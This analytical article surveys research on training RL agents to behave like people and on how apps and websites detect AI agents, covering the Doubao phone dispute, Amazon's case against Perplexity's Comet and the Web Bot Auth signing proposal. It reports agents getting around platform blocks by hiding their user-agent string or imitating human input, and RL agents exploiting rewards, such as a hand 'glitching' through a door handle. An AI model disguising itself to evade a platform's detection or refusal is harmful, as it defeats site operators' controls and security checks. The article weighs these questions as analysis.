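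These scores rest on very few recordings of people. Each task had 25, and the team trained on nine-tenths of them, which left two or three for comparison. In a separate check, 19 judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was the person. If an agent moved exactly like people, judges would pick it half the time. They picked RLPD 24% of the time without MAQ and 39% with it. Each agent received 76 judgements, so the margin of error on the 39% is about 11 points, and judges could probably still tell RLPD with MAQ from a person.

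The judges' responses also showed that an agent can succeed without looking human. SAC opened the door in 43% of attempts, but almost no judge mistook it for a person. RLPD succeeded in 96% of attempts by pressing the handle with the back of its hand, which one judge described as "glitching its hand through the door handle". The task reward depended on opening the door, which didn't require a human grip.

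### Penalties in games and driving

Earlier researchers penalised particular habits. In 3D games, RL agents often jerk left and right or spin to look for targets, which tires a person but not an agent. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, counted an agent's left-right reversals within each window of eight moves, as well as its full turns, and subtracted a penalty for both from its reward.

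A fixed penalty worked badly. In a game about collecting bananas, it gave the lowest score of any method, and the agent stopped shaking but spun about as much as an unpenalised one. The team's alternative adjusts the penalty to the agent's progress:

weight = W / ( 1 + exp( −(recent score − target) / h ) )

W is the maximum weight and h sets how gradually the penalty increases. The team suggests a target of 80% of an unpenalised agent's best score. When the score is well below the target, the weight is close to zero, so the agent can learn the game first. With this method, spinning almost disappeared and shaking fell sharply, with little loss in score.

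The penalty did reduce performance in a game where the agent had to find a hidden platform, because turning around is a good way to search. Whenever the agent did well, the penalty grew and made the platform harder to find again. In a laser-tag game, even the unpenalised agent stopped most of its shaking and spinning during training, so a reward for success alone can remove a habit that people don't have.

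This approach only removes habits that someone has thought to list. A more general one is to imitate people first, then penalise the agent for departing from that imitation. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) does this for a version of Diplomacy without messages. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. The method, piKL, applies the penalty while the agent plans a move rather than during training. With a light penalty, the agent scored about 5% higher than with unpenalised search and predicted human moves about 6% better. With a penalty 100 times as strong, it matched the pure imitator at predicting human moves and played much better.

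Human-likeness helped in Diplomacy, probably because the other players follow human conventions. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an agent, DORA, that learned without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) reports a similar result for driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching their destination and 0 otherwise. Their method, HR-PPO, adds a small penalty for departing from a policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving. The table gives results on the 200 training scenes.

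| Training | Reached destination | Distance from the human path | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with recorded human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.2% | 0.31 | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| RL only | 93.4% | 1.32 | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| RL with the human penalty | 93.4% | 0.54 | 3.0% | 10.1% |

The penalty had almost no downside in this test, and it reduced collisions with human drivers from 27.3% to 14.7% on 10,000 unseen scenes. The drivers were recorded and couldn't react to the agent, so this is only a rough test of how it would cope with people on a road.

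HR-PPO's penalty also differs in form from the usual one, which mainly discourages an agent from doing things that the reference policy rarely does. Cornelisse and Vinitsky instead penalise the agent for neglecting things that people do:

D = Σₐ π_human(a) · log( π_human(a) / π_agent(a) )

This form of the penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability for any human action approaches zero. People reach the invented phone setting by search 30% of the time and through the menus 70% of the time, and search is more reliable. At a penalty weight of 0.001, an agent trained with the usual form would practically never use the menus, while one trained with this form would use them in about one attempt in 430. That is far below 70%, so this kind of penalty can preserve a human habit without preserving how common it is.

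### Predicting a shopper's next action

Research on simulated shoppers is closer to the work of web agents, but its goal is to create artificial customers for purposes such as testing websites. Researchers therefore reward a model for choosing the action a particular person took next rather than for carrying out an instruction.

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides public data for this purpose. Over four weeks, 51 people shopped normally on Amazon while a browser extension recorded what they did. They also answered questions about their personality and shopping habits. The cleaned data contain 527 sessions and 5,856 actions, of which 86.3% are clicks, 10.2% are text entries and 3.6% are decisions to leave without buying.

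The team first tested general models with prompting alone. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the right button or the exact text. GPT-4.1 did best, with 21.5% of its predictions correct. All four models clicked too often and left too rarely. People left at 4.4% of the test steps, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1, 0.6% for DeepSeek-R1, and none for Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. The team suspects such models lean towards completing the purchase. All four are now old, so current models may behave differently.

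*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these data in several ways. In the table, the F1 for action types weights clicking, typing and leaving equally, so a model that ignores a rare action scores much lower.

| Training | Exact next action | F1 for action type | F1 for buying or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 7.3% | 33.4% | 41.1% |
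| RL only | 24.7% | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.1% | 72.7% | 66.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 39.6% | 78.5% | 79.5% |

(Another table in the same paper gives 75.3% and 75.9% for the fine-tuned model's two F1 scores.)

RL alone more than tripled accuracy but narrowed the model's mix of actions. In the 902 test steps, people typed 76 times and left 40 times. The RL-only model typed four times, never left, and clicked mostly on purchase, review and search buttons.

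The reward included weights meant to prevent this. A correct text entry earned 2,000, most correct clicks earned 1,000, and correctly ending a session earned 1. But GRPO largely cancels these weights when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Only one action is correct at each recorded step, so if one attempt in a group matches it and the others earn only the formatting reward, the match gets nearly the same advantage whether its reward was 2,000 or 1. The weights mainly affect how a match compares with smaller terms, such as the formatting reward.

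A large reward also can't teach a model to type if the model never produces the right text. Fine-tuning the model before RL solves this problem, because the model already types and leaves some of the time when RL starts. RL after fine-tuning improved both accuracy and the balance between action types.

In *Shop-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a layered reward instead. A model earns 0.5 for valid formatting, 0.3 for the right type of action and up to 0.2 for filling in the required fields. It earns much more, up to 1,000, if the button name or search text is close enough to the real one. Confident reasoning earns a small bonus. Partial credit gives a near miss a higher reward than a complete miss in the same group, so GRPO doesn't cancel it. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a private set of shopping sessions.

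| Training | Exact next action | Correct action type | F1 for action type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.3% | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| RL only, all-or-nothing reward | 1.0% | 6.2% | 9.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.8% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then all-or-nothing RL | 16.6% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then layered RL | 27.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |

Most of the gain from layered RL came from predicting when shoppers would leave. Accuracy on those steps rose from 49.8% to 81.8%, while exact accuracy rose only from 4.9% to 7.4% for clicks and from 3.8% to 7.5% for text entries. The team had made leaving nearly as common as the other actions, and 512 of the 1,879 test steps were exits. A program that always predicted leaving would score 27.2%, almost as high as the trained model.

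The narrowing is clearer in two smaller models. The 0.5-billion-parameter version also reached 27.7%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute almost entirely to predicting "terminate" too often. RL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version's exact accuracy from 10.9% to 24.1%, but the share of real clicks it recognised as clicks fell from 15.1% to 6.5%.

These models left too often, whereas Customer-R1's RL-only model never left. In both cases, RL appears to have favoured the easiest source of reward, which was a common click in OPeRA and leaving in Shop-R1's balanced data. Leaving was easy because it requires no button name or text.

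Accuracy can hide this collapse. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the layered action reward with an all-or-nothing one but kept the rest of their method, exact accuracy barely changed, at 27.0%. But the F1 for action types fell from 31.3% to 12.1%, because so many of the model's actions were to leave.

### Matching the next action and matching the mix

These failures arise partly because the reward, like step matching in phone agents, favours always making the most common choice over making each choice as often as people do. Suppose shoppers leave at 10% of the pages they reach, and nothing on the page or in their history predicts when they will leave. A model that never leaves would match the shoppers 90% of the time, compared with 82% for one that leaves at random as often as they do.

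The difference is much larger over a whole session. The shoppers visit ten pages on average, and so does the model that copies their mix. The more accurate model continues until it reaches its step limit.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem in principle, because it scores a model by the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the recorded action. A model gets the best average score when its probabilities match the true proportions. In this example, a model that gives leaving a 10% chance averages −0.33, one that gives it a 1% chance averages −0.47, and one that gives it no chance averages minus infinity.

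The more predictable people are, the less conflict there is between predicting each action and reproducing the overall mix of actions. If a shopper's history showed exactly when they would leave, a perfectly accurate model would also reproduce the mix. Information about individuals can make their actions easier to predict. In Customer-R1, the best model's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 28.9% when it was given the wrong shoppers' profiles.

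Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, tested the effect on complete sessions. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each of two existing methods, Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, and compared the resulting agents with shoppers on a large East Asian marketplace. They also tested RecVerse, their own screenshot-based agent, after imitation learning and again after RL.

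| Shopper | Steps per session | Click rate | Item-page view rate | Add-to-cart rate | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.5 | 9.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 13.5% |
| Shop-R1 | 19.8 | 3.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Customer-R1 | 19.9 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| RecVerse after imitation | 15.3 | 5.7% | 24.6% | 14.1% | 5.5% |
| RecVerse after RL | 16.3 | 7.8% | 32.9% | 20.0% | 4.9% |

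The agents trained to match single actions browsed for too long and rarely bought anything, as expected from the example. RecVerse's RL stage scores whole sessions instead. It brought the agent's rates of clicking and viewing items closer to people's, but moved its session length, basket additions and purchases further from theirs.

Few studies compare agents with people both before and after training. RecVerse does, but it rewarded resemblance to shoppers, so it doesn't show what effect a reward for finishing tasks would have.

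Even a reward for whole sessions can favour the wrong mix. One part of RecVerse's reward compares how many times the agent and one real shopper took each kind of action:

R = −Σₐ | N_agent(a) − N_person(a) | / ( N_person(a) + 0.1 )

If the agent buys something and the person didn't, it loses 10. If the person bought something and the agent didn't, it loses only 0.91. Under this term alone, the agent does better by buying only when the chance that the person bought is above about 92%. A second term rewards the agent for choosing the same kinds of products as the person, which pushes it to interact more. Tang and colleagues found that increasing the weight of that term from 1 to 1,000 roughly doubled how often the agent matched people's chosen items, from 3.7% to 7.2%. But it also made the agent less human-like in average session length, widening the gap from 0.3 to 2.8 steps.

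Judges who compared complete sessions preferred the real shopper's session to RecVerse's 74% of the time, and to that of the strongest earlier screenshot-based agent 98% of the time.

To reproduce the human mix, a reward would have to compare many of the agent's sessions with sessions from many people, as it would to reproduce the spread of taps.

### When human-likeness reduces success

Making an agent more human-like lowers its performance when people's methods earn less reward than the alternatives. In the invented phone example, copying people's mix of search and menus gives a success rate of 69%, compared with 90% for always searching. If search and menus worked equally well, copying people would not lower the success rate. The losses in hammering and in the search for the hidden platform probably come from similar conflicts between human-likeness and reward.

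When human-likeness and success conflict, the strength of the constraint determines how much success falls. In the banana game, the fixed penalty was too strong, while the adjustable one reduced success only slightly. As Cornelisse and Vinitsky strengthened their driving penalty, the cars left the road more often. A hard restriction such as MAQ's codebook is less flexible than a penalty, because the agent can't make a movement that isn't in the codebook, however large the reward.

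Poor human data can also make an agent perform worse. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the recorded driving in their simulator, more than 12% of cars left the road, partly because the team had to infer people's steering and acceleration from noisy position data. With a small penalty, the RL agent ignored most of these errors, and only 3.5% of cars left the road. A larger penalty made the agent copy more of them. Better data might avoid this problem, but if a developer selects only skilled people, the agent will resemble experts rather than people in general.

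### What carries over to phone agents

The benefits seen in Diplomacy and driving are the least likely to carry over to phone and web agents. In both, the agent had to anticipate people, so knowing their habits improved its results. An alarm app responds the same way whether or not its user behaves like a person. Human conventions may matter more when the agent writes messages or arranges meetings with other people.

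The hand experiments concern physical movement, which most phone agents leave to the harness. In the phone study by Zhu and colleagues, changing the agents' input behaviour usually had little effect on task success, although one condition reduced it severely. A codebook could in principle contain longer routines, such as opening a search box, typing and pressing Enter. But MAQ finishes each routine before selecting the next, and on a phone a pop-up could appear partway through.

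The shopping studies use more similar actions, but the OPeRA experiments leave out scrolling, which made up two-thirds of the original recordings and is a large part of phone use. The bigger difference is that the shoppers were free to change their minds. In 39% of OPeRA sessions, the person left without starting a purchase. A simulated customer should reproduce that, but if an agent has been told to buy a particular kettle, copying this behavior would reduce its task success.

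A fair comparison would require people to carry out the same instructions as the agent. None of these experiments trained a phone or web agent both to complete its owner's task and to resemble such people, so the size of the trade-off for those agents is unknown. It is probably small for choices that don't affect the result, such as which of two equally good menus to open, and larger for habits that cause mistakes or leave tasks unfinished.

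## How platforms recognise and treat agents in use

Resembling a person might give an agent access to apps and websites that block agents, a benefit that none of those experiments rewarded. Whether it would help depends on how the platform recognises the agent. The platform could use the agent's behaviour, its device (including the permissions its software holds), its network identity (such as its internet address and browser headers), or a label in which the agent declares itself. RL can change only the behaviour, so a block based on anything else isn't evidence about RL.

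Platforms seldom disclose which clue they used to recognise an agent. Two public disputes, one over a phone in China and one over a shopping agent in the United States, offer some hints through the events and their order. Neither dispute provides a comparison of an agent before and after RL.

### The Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, previewed an assistant that could operate a whole phone. The assistant, named after the company's AI model, Doubao, ran on the nubia M153, an engineering sample that the manufacturer ZTE sold in small numbers. Owners could ask it aloud to order a takeaway, book tickets, compare prices or reply to a WeChat message (China Daily, 2025). It needed deep permissions that the phone's manufacturer had to authorise, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025).

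Within days, owners who used the assistant to run WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, saw the message "there is an abnormality in the login environment", and WeChat logged them out. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, reported similar problems with two large banks' apps. The restrictions soon extended to Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

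Tencent denied taking direct action against the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Lawfare reports that WeChat said the phone had triggered the app's high-risk security controls. ByteDance answered that users authorised the permissions, started each automated task themselves and could interrupt it. But it also disabled the assistant's control of WeChat and announced that the assistant would stop operating banking and payment apps, collecting rewards meant for active human users, and playing in some competitive games.

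Reports from that month conflict on how apps detected the assistant. In Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025), Alibaba's apps were reportedly blocking attempts to log in from the phone, which suggests that they recognised the device. An Android app can read the phone's model name, so a platform can single out one handset without examining any taps. But Webull's *Why TikTok Owner's AI Phone Is Making China's Apps Nervous*, which relays South China Morning Post reporting, describes owners who could log in by hand and faced restrictions only when Doubao controlled the app. That suggests the apps detected the automation itself, either from how it tapped or from the permissions it used.

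A cybersecurity specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) blamed the simulated taps. This is plausible, since Zhu and colleagues' phone touch data show that a detector can easily pick out unmodified agents' taps and swipes. But the specialist was inferring this as an outsider, and the apps may not all have used the same method.

### Asking the apps first

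ByteDance launched a consumer version in September 2026 on a new phone, the nubia NaviX Ultra. The Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP) launched alongside it and lets developers declare whether the assistant may operate their apps. They can forbid all actions or only certain ones, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content.

For the first 30 days, the Doubao phone assistant didn't operate other companies' apps unless their developers had agreed. 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* explains that it could still set an alarm or create a calendar entry, because those tasks use the phone's own apps. On the phone's first day of sale, a reporter for 每日经济新闻 couldn't get it to post on the social network Xiaohongshu, order food through Meituan or shop on Taobao, though it readily used ByteDance's own apps (*豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026).

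In late September, during those 30 days, some NaviX Ultra owners who logged in to Honor of Kings got warnings about an abnormal environment or were forced offline. This is the best evidence in the dispute about how a platform recognised the agent. The assistant should not have been operating the game at the time, so its taps and swipes probably weren't the cause. The game more likely detected the phone or the software on it. Tencent's rules also support this explanation, since they forbid using unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins or systems with its games. If this explanation is right, neither RL nor more human-like swipes would have affected the warnings or disconnections.

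The notice period ended on 14 October, and ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, put the number at 151:

| Company | Apps that refused |
|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 65 |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 |
| Others, including banks, phone networks and the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi | 38 |

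(The true number may be higher. 罗 (2026), in *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名*, counted 153 and noticed that ByteDance had marked the Tencent and Alibaba entries "including but not limited to".)

People can still use all these apps by hand, but the assistant won't operate them. Developers who stayed silent can refuse later. 吕 suggests that developers' concerns vary by type of app: private messages in social apps, payments and liability in shopping apps, identity checks in banking apps, and cheating in games. Developers of rival AI apps are probably concerned about competition, because an assistant that operates their apps could come between them and their users.

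In December 2025, an app that wanted to keep the assistant out had to recognise it. Under SAEP, the app's developer can now send a refusal and rely on ByteDance to honour it. The assistant's behaviour then doesn't affect whether it gets in, although an app that doesn't trust ByteDance still has a reason to watch for the assistant.

### Comet on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon's servers communicate only with the browser on the user's computer, so the visit doesn't come from one of Perplexity's internet addresses.

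Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. It alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that bypassed the barrier (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Retraining a model would normally take longer than a day, so the barrier probably didn't depend on habits the model had learned.

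The central complaint was about the user-agent string, a short text that browsers send with each request and that normally identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have revealed when its assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent off Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

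The appeal depended on who was visiting Amazon's store. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without Apple visiting the store. Amazon replied that the assistant acts autonomously and takes directions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon also quoted Perplexity's description of an agent that "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

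In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for the court, sided with Perplexity. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith read "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and considered Perplexity's assistant a tool. On the facts before the court, the user accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping with the access.

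The court's reasoning would also apply to an agent that shops nothing like a person. The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" in these laws and did not decide that agents may hide what they are. It left open whether other facts would change the answer, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, also reports that Amazon had just begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised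 AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use.

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised the agent in some other way. It could have used behaviour, since FP-Agent distinguished Comet and six other agents from people almost perfectly on a test site. It could also have used browser attributes or network addresses, and its reported statements don't show which method it used. Recognition also costs money in staff time, and in the Perplexity case Amazon told the district court that its employees had spent many hours building tools to block Comet and detect its return.

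### How an agent can sign its requests

A user-agent string is weak identification because any software can send any string. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, automated software would identify itself with a cryptographic signature instead. Thibault Meunier, an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, presented early drafts in May 2025. He wrote the current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), with Major, who works at Google. It is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

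Suppose a company runs a shopping agent, and the agent visits an online kettle shop.

1. The company generates two linked keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives out the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, which can include the shop's address and an expiry time. It sends the signature along with a header, `Signature-Agent`, that gives the location of the directory.
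4. The shop, or a service such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone else made the signature or changed a signed part of the request.
5. The shop applies whatever rule it has for that company. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it opens, charge it or refuse it.

After the fourth step, the shop knows whose agent it is dealing with before the first click. If the agent then pastes text instantly or jumps straight to buttons, the shop learns nothing new about whether it is a person. The signature also stays valid if the company trains its model with RL or replaces it. So how human a signing agent seems doesn't affect whether the shop recognises it, although the shop may still watch its behaviour for signs of misuse.

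Under this scheme, a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is a person, because an agent can leave its requests unsigned. The scheme also suits agents that run on a company's own servers better than browsers like Comet, which send requests from the user's computer. If every copy of the browser contained the same private key, someone could extract it and impersonate the company, so the company would have to sign the requests elsewhere or issue separate keys. The scheme doesn't cover most phone agents. When an agent taps a button in WeChat, WeChat sends the request, so the agent has nothing to sign. Any declaration has to go through the phone's software, as in SAEP.

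An agent that identifies itself can lose access to sites. When Wang and colleagues tried Cloudflare's free blocking controls, the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Self-identification becomes attractive only if sites give agents that identify themselves some benefit, or can detect those that don't.

Agents that don't identify themselves also make agent traffic hard to count. A count of declared agents misses them, and a behavioural detector has a different problem: if agents are rare, most of the visitors it flags may be people. Many of the companies that publish traffic figures also sell bot protection, so it matters which method they used and how often it flags people by mistake.

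### Should agents resemble people?

Zhu and colleagues argue that agents need human-like behaviour to survive on platforms designed for people. The case for this is that someone who may order a kettle by hand should be able to have an agent order it. A shop that can detect the agent can refuse it for reasons that have little to do with safety. Perplexity accuses Amazon, which has its own shopping assistants, of doing this. It has also complained about the "pervasive advertising" that Amazon's shoppers face, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In China, the company with the most refusals on ByteDance's list is also one of ByteDance's main rivals.

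The Ninth Circuit's ruling supports part of this argument because it treats the visit as the user's own. The civil liberties groups that backed Perplexity also support part of it, but Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes their brief as opposing a broad reading of hacking law, which is not the same as endorsing disguise.

Site operators want to be able to tell agents from people. Amazon's spokesperson said that agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", and compared them to delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. Telling them apart also matters for security, because a thief's software emptying an account and an owner's agent shopping with it can look alike. If agents learn to imitate their owners, the platform loses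 one of its warning signs. It matters for billing too, because shops and apps offer rewards and advertising on the assumption that a person will see them. ByteDance accepted a version of this argument when it stopped its assistant from collecting rewards.

Consent can involve people who never chose to use an agent, which makes it more complicated than either company suggests. If an assistant reads a WeChat conversation to reply to it, the friend at the other end hasn't agreed to that.

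Supporters of delegation can reply that a platform could address most of these concerns without a ban, for example by asking the owner to confirm each payment. The operators' best answer is that disguising an agent would not have helped on a phone that Honor of Kings apparently recognised by its software, and would not change a contract that forbids agents. As agents behave more like the average person, platforms may also tighten their behavioural checks and wrongly flag more people whose input is unusual, such as blind keyboard users.

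Web Bot Auth, which is still being developed, is a compromise in which agents declare their identity, and both camps have objections to it. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), from a company that sells bot protection, points out that a signature proves who runs an agent but not what the agent is there to do. That's true, but a shop that knows who runs an agent can complain to the company or withdraw its access after misuse, which is much harder with an anonymous visitor. Behavioural detectors don't reveal intent either. Some classifiers can sometimes identify the model behind a session, but they can't tell whether its owner sent it to buy a kettle or to copy the catalogue.

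A harder objection to answer is that platforms may refuse agents that declare themselves. When ByteDance asked openly, about 150 apps refused, including most of those its customers use every day. Advocates of declaration can say that customers, regulators and courts can see and challenge an open refusal, whereas a disguised agent keeps its access only until the platform improves its detector. That does little for someone who bought the phone to order dinner by voice. Whether the refusals are fair is a question about competition and consumer rights, and making agents tap and scroll more like people wouldn't resolve it.
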